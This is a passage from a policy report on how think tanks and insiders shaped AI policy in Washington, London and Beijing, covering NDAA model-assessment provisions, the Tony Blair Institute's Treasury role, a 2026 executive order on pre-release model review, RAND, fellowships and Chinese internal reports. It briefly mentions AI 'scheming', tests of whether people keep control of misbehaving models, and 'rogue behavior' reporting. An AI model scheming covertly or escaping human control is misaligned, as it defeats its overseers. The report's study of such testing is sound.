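Section 1533, for example, requires the Pentagon to set up a team to write a standard framework for assessing the AI models the department uses, along with guidelines for models it may buy. The framework must cover matters such as performance, testing, security and compliance with ethical principles. The framework is due in June 2027, and the Pentagon must finish assessing its major AI systems by January 2028.

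At least two outside organisations saw their own work reflected in section 1533 of the National Defense Authorization Act. One was Apollo Research, which tests AI models for "scheming", the covert pursuit of aims that a model's developers did not intend. After the House had passed the bill, Apollo wrote in *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) that the section "closely reflects" a priority in the AI Action Plan and one of Apollo's own areas of policy research.

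Earlier that year Apollo had sent out a memorandum on testing AI for national security. It recommended that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies use their existing testing procedures to check whether models scheme and whether people could keep control of a model that misbehaved. The agencies would set an acceptable failure rate in advance and compare the results with it.

Both the act and the memorandum call for the Pentagon to test AI models methodically before relying on them, but many people held that view. Basumallik and colleagues' account of section 1533 doesn't include the more distinctive parts of Apollo's proposal. They mention no tests for scheming, and they note that Congress set no performance thresholds. If legislators had worked from the memorandum, at least some of its distinctive ideas would probably appear in the act.

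The other organisation was the America First Policy Institute, a Washington think tank founded in 2021 by veterans of Trump's first administration. Four days after Trump signed the act, the institute listed the provisions that had been its "focus" during the year in *AFPI Priorities in the FY26 NDAA* (2025). The list covers dozens of subjects, from military fitness standards to Chinese investment in Brazilian farming. It includes the model assessments in section 1533 and the committee that section 1535 creates to prepare the Pentagon for much more advanced AI.

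The institute didn't claim to have written or caused any of these provisions. Its list is weaker evidence than Apollo's memorandum because the institute compiled it after the act's contents were final. The list also leaves out anything the institute asked for in 2025 and didn't get.

The two organisations wanted the same provisions for partly different reasons. Apollo valued the section 1535 committee because it might prepare the Pentagon for a loss of human control over advanced AI. The institute listed the committee under "Government Efficiency and Readiness", next to measures to speed up AI adoption. A legislator could have supported the committee for either reason, or because the Action Plan had already asked the Pentagon to improve its framework for responsible AI.

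Neither document shows that its publisher caused section 1533. Better evidence would be an earlier draft whose unusual wording reappears in the bill, or a statement from the sponsor's office about where the text came from. Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin's method of comparing texts could detect reused wording if think tanks published the drafts they give to congressional staff. They often have good reason not to, since a legislator may not want to share the credit.

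The Pentagon may carry out the section in a way that neither organisation intended. Its AI strategy of January 2026 put the risks of moving too slowly above those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what people want. Kraus therefore thinks the assessments may give less weight to safety than the act's wording suggests. The duty to assess major systems also excludes those with fewer than 500 users in the department, and Basumallik and colleagues warn that these could include some of the most powerful systems.

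The committee on advanced AI has no staff or budget of its own. The Pentagon had to establish it by April 2026, but at the end of June there was no public sign that it had done so, though the act doesn't require an announcement. Senator Jim Banks wrote to the defence secretary in March to ask about the plans. Such letters may matter more to the committee's success than the original text did, and an outside organisation can ask a friendly senator to send one.

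### Alignment with the party in power

The America First Policy Institute openly shares the president's programme, which gives it an advantage over Apollo Research. In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which began a process for challenging state AI laws. The institute responded with Mahmood and Burtell's *An America First Federal AI Framework*, whose subtitle presents its recommendations as building on the order.

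The paper recommended that Congress set federal AI standards to protect families, encourage innovation and prevent politically biased outputs. The America First Policy Institute wanted these standards to distinguish protections such as child safety and transparency from "Colorado-style ideological mandates", a reference to Colorado's 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems.

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its own framework. According to the Wilson Center, the framework called for protecting children, preventing censorship and creating a national standard that would override some state AI laws but preserve states' powers over child protection. A reader comparing the two documents could easily conclude that the White House had adopted the institute's paper.

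The institute published its paper after Trump's order had already told White House staff to draft a national standard that left state child-safety laws alone. The paper could add arguments and details, but it could hardly have caused the president's choice. It looks more like drafting help for an ally, in Hall and Deardorff's sense, than persuasion.

Aligning a proposal with the president's aims may help more when he has no settled view on the issue. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, Dean Ball, who led the drafting of the plan, said his job interviewers wanted candidates who could predict Trump's position on questions he had never discussed with them, such as legal liability for harm caused by AI. Officials chosen this way will probably judge outside proposals by the same test. A think tank that can plausibly derive its proposal from the president's known aims may therefore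 do better than one with stronger evidence but the wrong political vocabulary.

An organisation can take this approach without belonging to the president's movement. Apollo Research presented its testing memorandum as a way to help agencies carry out the Action Plan. Apollo had worked on scheming by AI models before the plan existed, but the plan gave officials a reason to read about it.

Members of a governing party can also disagree with one another. In an interview for *Scaling Laws* recorded on his last day at the White House, Ball said the right was still working out its position on AI (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025). Some conservatives, he said, were enthusiastic about technology and wanted little regulation. Others distrusted the largest technology companies because of their effects on children and the economy, or because those companies had opposed Trump in his first term.

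This division had consequences in Congress. Two Republican senators, Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, agreed on a compromise over the proposed moratorium on state AI laws and then abandoned the compromise. The moratorium failed, even though the White House and much of the technology industry supported it. A think tank's proposal can therefore fail in a Congress controlled by the president's party, even when the think tank agrees with him completely. Agreeing with the president helps most with proposals he can carry out without Congress.

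### An invitation from the Treasury

The Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, founded by the former British prime minister, went from publishing AI proposals to advising ministers on them. Before the 2024 general election, the institute and Faculty, a London AI company, proposed an "AI mission control" in 10 Downing Street. They wanted the next prime minister to create it within 100 days, according to The Sunday Post, and estimated that AI could save the government £200 billion over five years.

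In February 2026 the Treasury invited both organisations, along with IBM, onto a panel on the use of AI in government. Dunton (2026), in *Treasury calls in private sector to help departments scale up AI use*, reported that the panel would examine individual AI programmes, test whether departments were learning from one another's trials, and advise on the government's overall approach. James Murray, the minister in charge of public spending, chaired its first meeting and said he wanted "the hard truths".

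The invitation gave the institute several of an insider's advantages. Its work would feed into preparations for the next spending review, in which the Treasury sets departments' budgets for several years. The institute therefore knew which decision officials were preparing and could reach them before they made it. Murray also told it that he wanted advice on where to prioritise investment, while most think tanks can only guess what advice the government wants.

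In return, the Treasury set the question, which made the institute's work for the panel state-embedded advice. The panel's task was to help departments use more AI, so a member who thought departments should use less would have had to challenge the premise. The Treasury also chose organisations that already supported its aim, as Calvert's model would predict.

Critics have focused on the institute's funding. According to the New Statesman, the foundation of Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle, has donated or pledged at least £257 million to the institute since 2021. Oracle has a large commercial interest in which companies can use Britain's public data. The institute's chief policy strategist replied that there was no conflict of interest, and the institute has described Ellison as one of many major funders.

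The institute may also have its own products to sell. *Blair bids to build own AI tools to rival Palantir*, by Geoghegan, Bulman and Ramalho da Silva, reported that the institute was developing AI tools to help political leaders make decisions and hoped to sell them to governments. Its sources were current and former staff, most of them unnamed, and the institute declined to comment. A job advertisement for an engineer to "evangelise" applied AI across the public sector supports part of the account. IBM and Faculty, the other organisations on the panel, already sell AI services.

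The Tony Blair Institute has also been criticized over access for companies. Amin and Geoghegan (2026) obtained documents that offered companies networking at party conferences for at least $25,000 a year (*Tony Blair Institute’s $25,000 corporate network “smells like cash for access”*). The institute denied any impropriety and accused the reporters of a partisan agenda (Geoghegan, 2026, *Tony’s minor tantrum*). openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* reported that the institute has also placed staff in the department that makes AI policy. By August 2026, a House of Commons committee was examining links between politicians and the AI industry (Bicer, 2026, *British politicians under scrutiny as many move into AI industry roles*).

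None of these reports proves that a donor dictated the institute's advice to the Treasury. But ministers learn less from the institute's support for an AI programme than they would from its opposition, as with any adviser whose leaning is known.

The institute may have changed policy. In July 2026 the government announced an AI taskforce for the prime minister, chaired by Lord Vallance, with the AI minister leading its work and attending cabinet. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* presented this as the first time AI had been at the centre of government. The taskforce strongly resembles the "mission control" of 2024, although it arrived about two years later than the institute and Faculty had wanted. But prime ministers often create central units for their priorities, and officials could have thought of this one without the institute's help.

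The national data library is weaker evidence of the institute's influence, because Labour had already promised the library, which would bring public data together, in its 2024 election manifesto. The institute published a report on how to build it in February 2025, two weeks after Ellison had complained to Blair at a public event that National Health Service data was "fragmented". Lighthouse Reports (2025) described the library as little more than an idea when it entered the manifesto, so the institute may still have influenced its design.

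The institute's experience is also a poor guide to what an ordinary think tank can expect from an invitation. It had more than 900 staff and a turnover of $145.3 million in 2023, whereas the New Statesman put the incomes of British counterparts such as Policy Exchange at £4.3 million. Few think tanks were founded by a former prime minister from the governing party. The Treasury might have ignored the same proposals from a smaller think tank.

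### The case for staying outside

Ball chose to give up this access in August 2025, when he left the White House after about four months. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, he gave two main reasons. He thought others would be better at carrying out the Action Plan, and he wanted to be free to propose ideas the White House had not approved.

Ball said the White House is "not about creative freedom", and he thought that was right. A staff member represents the president, so an experimental proposal can look like a change in policy. An outsider can try an idea and drop it if it doesn't work, with little harm to anyone else. Ball thought he could help the president's AI policy more from outside than by staying.

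Outsiders can also prepare proposals long before anyone in government needs them. Ball recalled having as little as 20 minutes to decide on a complicated question. He told Statecraft that the White House chief of staff could rarely look more than about ten days ahead. Officials working at this speed cannot develop a new policy from scratch, so they use ideas that they or others worked out earlier. A policy window opens when a problem, a workable proposal and political will briefly coincide, and an organisation with a finished proposal then has an advantage.

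This argument is stronger against political staff than against state-embedded bodies in general. A permanent advisory council, such as those the Netherlands kept after 1997, can also work on an idea for years. But a council that takes its questions from ministers may never study an idea that no minister has asked about.

Independent think tanks also have the advantage of being free to criticise. In *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* (2025), the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, praised most of the plan but objected that it contained no strategy for AI's risks to privacy and civil liberties. The foundation had warned in its consultation response that AI makes government surveillance much cheaper. An official who had helped write the plan could hardly have published that objection the day after its release. Outsiders don't always use this freedom. A think tank that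 hopes for more meetings at the White House has a reason to keep its criticism mild, and the foundation's objection took up one paragraph of a long and favourable article.

One proposal in the Action Plan is a fairly good test of whether an idea can start outside government and be adopted later, when an opportunity arises. The plan supports "focused research organizations", which work on a well-defined scientific problem that needs scale and coordination but will not soon be profitable. They might, for instance, build a dataset that is too large for a university laboratory to produce and has little commercial use for a company. The idea is about how science is organised in general, but the plan adopted it as a way to use AI in research.

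The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank in Washington, first published on these organisations in 2020 and later released a series of proposals for them from various experts. The Foundation for American Innovation included the idea in *Developing an AI Action Plan*, its response to the consultation, on 14 March 2025. The White House backed the idea that July. By then, advocates had been promoting it for five years, through two changes of president.

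This is better evidence of outside influence than either organisation's account of the defence act. The proposals predate the decision, and the plan uses the same unusual name. Officials might have decided independently that the Pentagon should test its AI models, but they are unlikely to have invented the same term for the same kind of research body, so the idea almost certainly came from outside. Its exact source is much less clear, since Ball or a colleague could have come across it in FAS's work, in the foundation's submission or somewhere else.

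The later stages went differently for another idea in the foundation's submission, investment in automated laboratories that scientists can operate remotely. The plan included the idea, and the National Science Foundation, a federal agency that funds research, later announced a $400 million network of such laboratories, with $380 million coming from the agency. The proposal reached the funding stage within about a year, although the agency may have wanted the laboratories anyway.

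The foundation had also advocated technology that lets the government check where advanced AI chips are, to make them harder to smuggle to China. Several other respondents to the consultation asked for something similar, but the plan recommended only that agencies explore the idea. Location checks raise more objections than a new kind of research grant, because chip companies would have to cooperate and officials would have to decide what to do when a chip turned up in the wrong country.

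## Does personal access count for more than a formal position?

In 2026, President Trump made several decisions about AI after speaking privately to people he trusted, and at least once he dropped a proposal that his staff had spent months preparing. These cases give some idea of how much a personal relationship can outweigh a formal position. Most of what we know about them comes from unnamed officials and executives, many of whom wanted a particular result.

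### The order Trump postponed

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. White House officials worried about attacks on banks and other infrastructure, and began drafting an executive order under which companies would voluntarily let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 90 days before release. Some companies preferred about 14 days, according to *White House postpones executive order on AI* (Gold and Holmes, 2026).

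David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March, when he left to co-chair the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The council advises the president but has no power over executive orders. Three officials briefed Sacks on the draft AI safety order, and he indicated that he could accept it, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*, which drew on reports by the Washington Post and Politico. Late on 20 May he started to object. The next morning he called Trump without telling White House staff, and Trump cancelled the signing ceremony a few hours before it was due to start.

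Sacks argued that companies would feel obliged to wait for government clearance even though the order called the scheme voluntary. He also thought that reviews could delay small updates and that a later president could make the system much stricter. According to Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump*, officials replied that minor updates were exempt and that the order wouldn't bind a later president. The second reply doesn't fully answer him, because a later president would find it easier to tighten an existing review procedure than to create a strict one from scratch.

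Press accounts conflict on who else called Trump. The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also persuaded him not to sign. Musk denied it, and Meta said Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only afterwards (The Straits Times, *Who killed Trump’s AI order?*). The evidence about Sacks is better. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had told others that Sacks changed Trump's mind (reprinted in Hindustan Times, *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*). But several of these reports may rely on the same few people, and officials who had lost an argument had a reason to describe it as an ambush. Trump said only that he disliked parts of the text and didn't want to endanger America's lead over China (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*).

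If the reports are right, Sacks had more influence over the order than the officials in charge of it, even though he had given up his White House post. He still had the president's trust, the officials had shown him the draft, and he knew when Trump would sign it. An equally persuasive critic at a think tank would probably have learned of the text too late and had no way to reach the president that morning.

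Sacks's advice was also easy for Trump to accept because Trump already wanted few restrictions on AI. Calvert's model predicts that a decision-maker will often listen to advisers who share his leaning. According to the Journal, Trump's aides have had much less success convincing him that AI has serious drawbacks, although some of them see him every day. We therefore can't tell from this case whether Sacks could have persuaded Trump to regulate AI more strictly.

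The victory was also only partial. Wiles and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, urged Trump to sign a shorter version of the order, and he did in early June. It asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their models, according to *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026). Like the earlier draft, it doesn't let the government block a release. So Sacks's call delayed the order by less than two weeks and may have cut the maximum review period by 60 days, but the final order kept the voluntary review. By October the Commerce Department had used the process on leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026).

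Wiles and Bessent had powerful jobs, but they also had personal access to the president, so the events of June don't show that formal procedure prevailed over personal access. A less trusted chief of staff might have been unable to revive the order.

### The regulator that stalled and the accord that passed

The next dispute was over a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the chief scientist of Google's parent company, for an industry-funded body that would set safety standards for AI companies. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokerage firms and is funded by them. Officials circulated a draft executive order, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

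Many executives supported the idea, but Zuckerberg, Musk and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, each told Trump separately that they opposed it, according to the Journal. They objected that the body could concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and worried about who would run it. These are reasonable objections to a regulator funded by the companies it regulates. But Meta and Musk's SpaceX compete with those three companies, so it is hard to separate the argument from the commercial interest.

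*Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (The News International, 2026) summarises a milder account of Zuckerberg's part from Business Insider. In it, Trump called Zuckerberg in the week of 17 August. Zuckerberg argued that anyone appointed to the body should share Trump's preference for light regulation, but didn't ask him to abandon the plan. The plan was still under consideration in early September, but by mid-month the Journal was reporting that Trump had not agreed to it. Both accounts could be accurate, since an adviser can weaken a proposal without asking anyone to reject it.

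Zuckerberg then helped produce an alternative. In late September he sat next to Mike Johnson, the House Speaker, at a state dinner for the Chinese president, and they discussed AI regulation. Zuckerberg suggested to Huang that the main companies agree on a set of principles, then sent other executives a draft. On 29 September Trump released it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026), which relied on a report by the news site Semafor. Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and SpaceX signed it.

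A dinner conversation became presidential policy in about a week, whereas the White House team had spent months on the review order. Access clearly helped, since few people can discuss a proposal with the Speaker one week and present it to the president the next. But the one-page accord was also much easier to adopt. The companies promised to check their own models, hire outside auditors and have their boards review the results. They accepted no legal duties, and no agency had to find staff or money. Trump called the promises "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

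### What the task force had produced by December

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force, the task force Trump announced on 4 October. Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer with no background in technology. His three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. Bessent, Wiles, Vice President JD Vance and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, are members. Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside government, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*.

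Trump therefore put both sides of the May dispute in one group. Bessent and Wiles favour some oversight, while Sacks and Michael worry that new rules would slow development or reduce competition, as Curi reported. But the charter gives opponents of binding rules an advantage. It tells the task force to plan for threats from AI "while preventing overregulation and regulatory capture" (control of a regulator by the industry it is supposed to oversee), according to Arab News' *White House AI task force will prevent ‘overregulation’*. Opponents can cite that wording, so members who want binding rules have to show that these wouldn't be overregulation.

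The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to report, until about 12 February 2027. Trump can extend its term or move its work to an agency. At its first official meeting, it asked the president's science and technology council to assess AI risks in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use threats, and the control and accountability of models. Semafor's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026) first reported the request.

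Sacks co-chairs that council with Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser. Its members include Zuckerberg, Huang and Larry Ellison of Oracle, according to The Insider's *Трамп назначил своих советников по ИИ, среди них Цукерберг, Брин и Хуанг*, a Russian-language report on the first appointments. Three people who reportedly opposed earlier oversight plans are therefore on the council that will tell the task force how dangerous AI is.

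Sacks can now influence the same decision through the council's report, in the task force's discussions, and by calling the president, while a think tank can usually only send the task force a paper. Even so, the report's conclusions aren't settled. Kratsios was one of the officials who briefed Sacks on the May draft, so the co-chairs may disagree about government reviews, and the council can consult outside experts.

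Shortly before its first official meeting, the task force told companies to report "rogue behavior" by their models and fix it immediately, according to Semafor's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026). By early December, Michael had also begun work on a system for companies to warn the government about breaches and hacks. But the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to The Next Web's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Separately, the White House has asked staff at the government's AI testing centre to report to it informally, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

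On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates for the promises in the accord, which originally had no dates. By the end of the month, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for those controls in place, and will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance. The promises are still voluntary, and the companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

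The dates make it easier to check whether companies are following the accord, which calls for them to hire an auditor by 31 December. But the task force has mostly helped carry out a proposal that Zuckerberg circulated before the group was formed. It has until February to make its own recommendations, and Trump may accept more of them than he accepted from his staff in May.

The task force's authority also depends entirely on Trump. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, complained that the initiative had no lasting strategy authorised by Congress, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Trump could dissolve the task force with an announcement, unlike the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created. The next president also has no obligation to read the task force's report.

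### RAND and the 2023 executive order

Think tanks can get personal access by hiring people who have worked in government. Jason Matheny, a former member of the National Security Commission on AI, advised the Biden White House on technology and national security before becoming president of RAND in 2022. Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, had also worked at the White House. Both men therefore knew the officials working on AI and how the White House made decisions.

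In December 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that RAND had played a significant part in drafting the executive order on AI that President Biden signed that October. Bordelon relied on a recording of an internal RAND meeting and on a researcher who knew about the drafting. RAND reportedly influenced what the order said about reporting requirements for developers of the most powerful models and about the use of AI to create biological threats.

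RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has long worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Critics suspected that RAND had brought its funder's priorities into the order. RAND replied that its job is to give policymakers research. Security agencies had also asked it to analyse these risks, so at least some of the work was state-embedded advice as defined here.

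The order might have included similar provisions without RAND. In July 2023 the White House had already persuaded seven AI companies to promise to test their models before release and share information about risks. RAND may mainly have helped with drafting, such as by supplying technical details for a policy that officials already wanted. A recording of RAND staff describing their own work can show that they took part, but not what officials would have written without them.

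RAND's part in the order, however large, didn't keep it in force. Biden had used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president emergency powers over industry, to make companies share safety test results for models above a certain size. Trump repealed the order on his first day in office in January 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026). It had lasted less than 15 months. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 to require regular reports from the companies, but never finished it.

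The officials RAND had access to left with Biden, and the executive order it had helped them write was one a later president could revoke without Congress. An act of Congress would have been harder to undo, as the survival of the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Congress created by statute, suggests.

Yet the idea returned without the people who had promoted it. The draft that Trump rejected in May 2026 also included a way for the government to learn about advanced models before their release, though this time it was voluntary. He signed a version of that draft in June. No published account credits RAND with the revival. Officials had become worried about Mythos, and government testing was an obvious response.

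### Dean Ball and the Action Plan

A think tank researcher can also join the government and write policy directly. Dean Ball was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute at George Mason University, and wrote a newsletter on AI policy. In April 2025 he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. There he led the drafting of the AI Action Plan and decided which of thousands of outside proposals to put in front of senior officials.

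The plan, published in July, left out at least one of Ball's own proposals. In a paper published that April, he had proposed that the government authorise private bodies to certify AI developers. Developers who chose to join would get some protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. Ball may never have suggested this to his colleagues, so its absence doesn't prove that they rejected it. But someone who drafts a president's plan has to write what the president and his agencies will support, and that can exclude the drafter's most original ideas.

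Ball's influence on the plan outlasted his job. The Wilson Center's review found that agencies kept carrying out the plan for at least a year after he left. Once Trump had approved the text, agencies could follow it without Ball's help. Sacks's influence in May 2026, by contrast, depended on being able to reach the president at the right moment. But Ball's work still depends on the president, because Trump or a successor could replace the plan as easily as Trump repealed Biden's order.

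After leaving government, Ball joined the Foundation for American Innovation, one of the think tanks that had submitted ideas for the plan. The foundation gained someone who knew which officials handled AI and what they needed from outsiders. That knowledge will become less useful as those officials leave.

### Fellowships that place specialists in government

Most think tanks cannot count on one of their researchers getting a White House job. Some organisations instead run fellowships, which pay AI specialists to work for a year or two in a congressional office or a federal agency. TechCongress has placed technologists in Congress since 2016. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, places fellows, many of whom specialise in AI or biosecurity, in agencies, congressional offices and think tanks.

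A fellowship is perhaps the most direct form of drafting help. The office gets a trained person at little or no cost, and the fellow can brief a legislator, question witnesses or write part of a bill. Congress particularly needs such people because in 1995 it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had employed experts on technology. A fellow also learns which bills are moving and who is working on them, which a think tank would otherwise have to find out from outside.

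In October 2023 Bordelon reported in Politico that Horizon's money came mainly from Open Philanthropy, whose largest donors were the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic. Critics said the fellows could steer Congress towards speculative catastrophes and away from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination. They also feared licences for advanced models would favour companies already in the lead. Horizon replied that its funders did not choose the fellows or direct their work, and that fellows answered to the offices where they worked.

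The critics and Horizon could both be right. A funder can affect the advice Congress receives without ever giving an instruction, by paying for more specialists in one subject than in another. If most applicants to a programme worry about catastrophic risks, most of its fellows probably will too. But a legislator who disagrees with a fellow can give the work to someone else, and a legislator with no interest in AI is unlikely to ask for an AI fellow.

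The same concern applies to industry money. Politico reported in December 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped pay for a group of AI fellows in Senate offices. The American Association for the Advancement of Science, which ran the programme, said the companies had no say in who the fellows were or where they worked. Companies and safety-minded donors could both gain from more congressional staff who understand AI, even if those staff never promote a funder's proposals.

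None of these reports measured whether offices with fellows adopted more of the funders' preferred policies. Comparing those offices with all others would be misleading, because legislators who ask for an AI fellow already care about AI. A better study would compare them with offices that applied for a fellow and didn't get one. If the two groups had sponsored similar bills beforehand, a later difference in their AI bills would be fairly good evidence that the fellows had caused it.

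## What decides adoption in China, where most policy institutes belong to the state?

Advisers in Washington and London may work inside or outside government, and that difference could help explain which proposals succeed there. Advisers' positions vary much less in China, where most policy institutes are public bodies, either research units of the party and government or centres in public universities, according to *Whispering advice, roaring praises* (Grünberg and Stec, 2024), a report by the German research institute MERICS. Most are state-embedded bodies under the definition used in this report, although Chinese officials call them think tanks.

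About 2,000 groups advise Beijing, according to SCMP's *China's think tanks need to do more*, and leaders can act on only a small share of what they propose. If nearly all of these groups belong to the state, both those that succeed and those that don't, then belonging to the state can't explain why some succeed. It may still be close to a requirement for being considered at all.

### The institutes

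The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), one of the most influential institutes in AI policy, belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Its engineers and policy analysts have also worked closely with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, according to *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023).

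State academies, such as the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), study a much wider range of subjects and are less closely tied to any one regulator. Universities also have policy centres. One of them, Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, has studied other countries' rules on algorithms and recommended lessons for China.

China also has a few private institutes. Wuthnow and Chen (2020), in *China's 'New-Type' Private Think Tanks*, found that these had become more prominent, but that the continuing influence of state-run institutes was a major constraint on them.

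### Internal reports and leaders' comments

A Chinese scholar who wants to change a policy will often send leaders a confidential report instead of publishing one. Zhao (2022), in *Dig Deep and Reach Wide*, interviewed six officials who compile these reports, nine scholars and three university administrators. A typical report is about 6,000 words long. It describes a problem, proposes a solution and names who should act. A local party office can forward it to the party's General Office in Beijing, which edits reports into internal journals for the top leaders. Twenty-five elite institutes can send reports to the General Office directly.

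A leader who wants action on a report writes a comment on it, called a *pishi*. The comment can approve a policy and name the officials who should handle it, which gives the matter priority, according to China Media Project's *Written Comments*. Depending on its wording, a *pishi* can be anything from a polite acknowledgement to an order. One scholar told Zhao about two reports with such comments. On one, the leader asked a named official to have a particular department deal with the problem, and ministries soon investigated. On the other, the leader asked only that the "relevant departments" study the report, and little happened.

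Institutes value these comments even when policy stays the same. Some have paid up to 100,000 yuan for a report that received a comment from a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest body. The average academic at the time earned 90,000 to 120,000 yuan a year. Universities may also treat such a comment as roughly equal to an article in a leading international journal.

Local governments also award points for the information their departments submit. In the city of Yinchuan, every department must submit at least 20 pieces of information a month and gets 20 points for doing so. A single report that receives a comment from a central leader earns 30 points. The scheme rewards departments for getting attention, whether or not anyone carries out the proposal.

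Universities submitted 25,805 reports in 2019, more than three times as many as in 2011, and recorded 11,539 of them (45 per cent) as accepted by government agencies. This rate isn't comparable with the one for British select committees, because a Chinese agency can accept a report for circulation without agreeing to any of its proposals. One official told Zhao that the General Office receives tens of thousands of reports a year and that the "core leader", Xi Jinping, comments on only a few hundred. If so, Xi probably comments on no more than 2 or 3 per cent of them.

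Outsiders can't check most of this, because the reports and comments are classified. An institute can say that a leader praised its work, but readers can't see the praise or what officials did next. Universities also report their own acceptance figures, and they have a good reason to count generously because appraisals of their leaders take *pishi* into account.

Party offices began to seek out academics in the early 2010s partly because they distrusted reports from local governments and ministries' institutes. Local officials had obstructed people who tried to tell Beijing about local problems, and critics accused the institutes of favouring their ministries. Academics had less at stake, which should make their advice easier to trust, as in Crawford and Sobel's model. A ministry's institute may have excellent access to the ministry and still be less credible to the leaders above that ministry.

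Private institutes can sometimes use the same channel. In 2018 one in Shenzhen submitted a report, but it needed the city's party office to forward it. Xi's comments on the report helped set the outline of a plan for the Greater Bay Area, a region that includes Hong Kong, Macau and nearby mainland cities. Zhao describes such cases as uncommon.

### Rank, personal ties and expertise

Some of the most systematic evidence on what makes a Chinese institute influential comes from the public policy scholar Xufeng Zhu. In 2004, Zhu approached 1,124 policy institutes registered with the science ministry for a survey. *Does “Revolving Door” Matter?* analyses replies from the heads of 288 of them, 161 sponsored by the government and 127 at universities. Only 13 other institutes gave usable replies, too few to analyse.

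Zhu measured influence on decision-makers, academics and the media, using two counts of activity for each. Comments from government leaders, one of these counts, were much rarer than the other activities. To measure personal ties, Zhu asked think tank heads how many officials of different ranks and how many journalists they knew, and how many outside organisations they had joined. Heads counted as knowing an official if they could at least talk with that person when they met a second time.

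Institutes whose heads had larger networks had more influence on decision-makers and the media. Official rank and expertise also mattered. Chinese public institutes have ranks like those of government departments. Of the government-sponsored institutes, 25 per cent ranked above the middle "division" level, compared with 9 per cent of university institutes. In earlier work using the same survey, Zhu found that government-sponsored institutes benefited more from their administrative links, while the others relied more on whom their heads knew.

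The government-sponsored institutes had more influence on decision-makers than the university institutes did, which suggests that closeness to the state helps even where almost every institute is fairly close to it. But the university institutes had more influence on academics, and the two groups were about equally influential overall.

About half of the institute heads had come directly from a different kind of organisation, such as a government agency. Their institutes had no more influence than similar ones, and the heads had smaller networks. Zhu attributes this to Chinese officials losing much of their status when they leave office. Unlike American officials, they cannot expect to return after the next election. RAND and the Foundation for American Innovation both gained people with recent White House experience, but a Chinese institute that copied them might benefit much less.

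Zhu's survey measures attention better than adoption. An institute could score well by sending officials many reports that they read and rejected, and the institute heads were describing their own contacts and successes. Influence may also produce ties, because officials are likely to get to know the head of an institute whose work they already use. The survey predates all of China's rules on AI and the party's drive since 2013 to build "new-type" think tanks.

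### The rules on algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI

China's first binding AI rules show more directly how ideas reach a regulator. In 2021, the CAC led the writing of rules on recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see in news apps and online shops. It followed with rules on synthetic media in 2022 and generative AI in 2023. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, looked for the origin of each provision in the final text of the first two sets. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), he concluded that Xi and other top leaders had set the general direction but left the details to officials, scholars, journalists and companies.

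The main aim, controlling which news people saw, came from the party, so no institute had to argue for it. In 2016 the founder of ByteDance said that its popular news app, Toutiao, did not need an editor-in-chief. The party's newspaper replied that algorithms made one even more necessary, and in 2018 the CAC blocked downloads of the app for three weeks.

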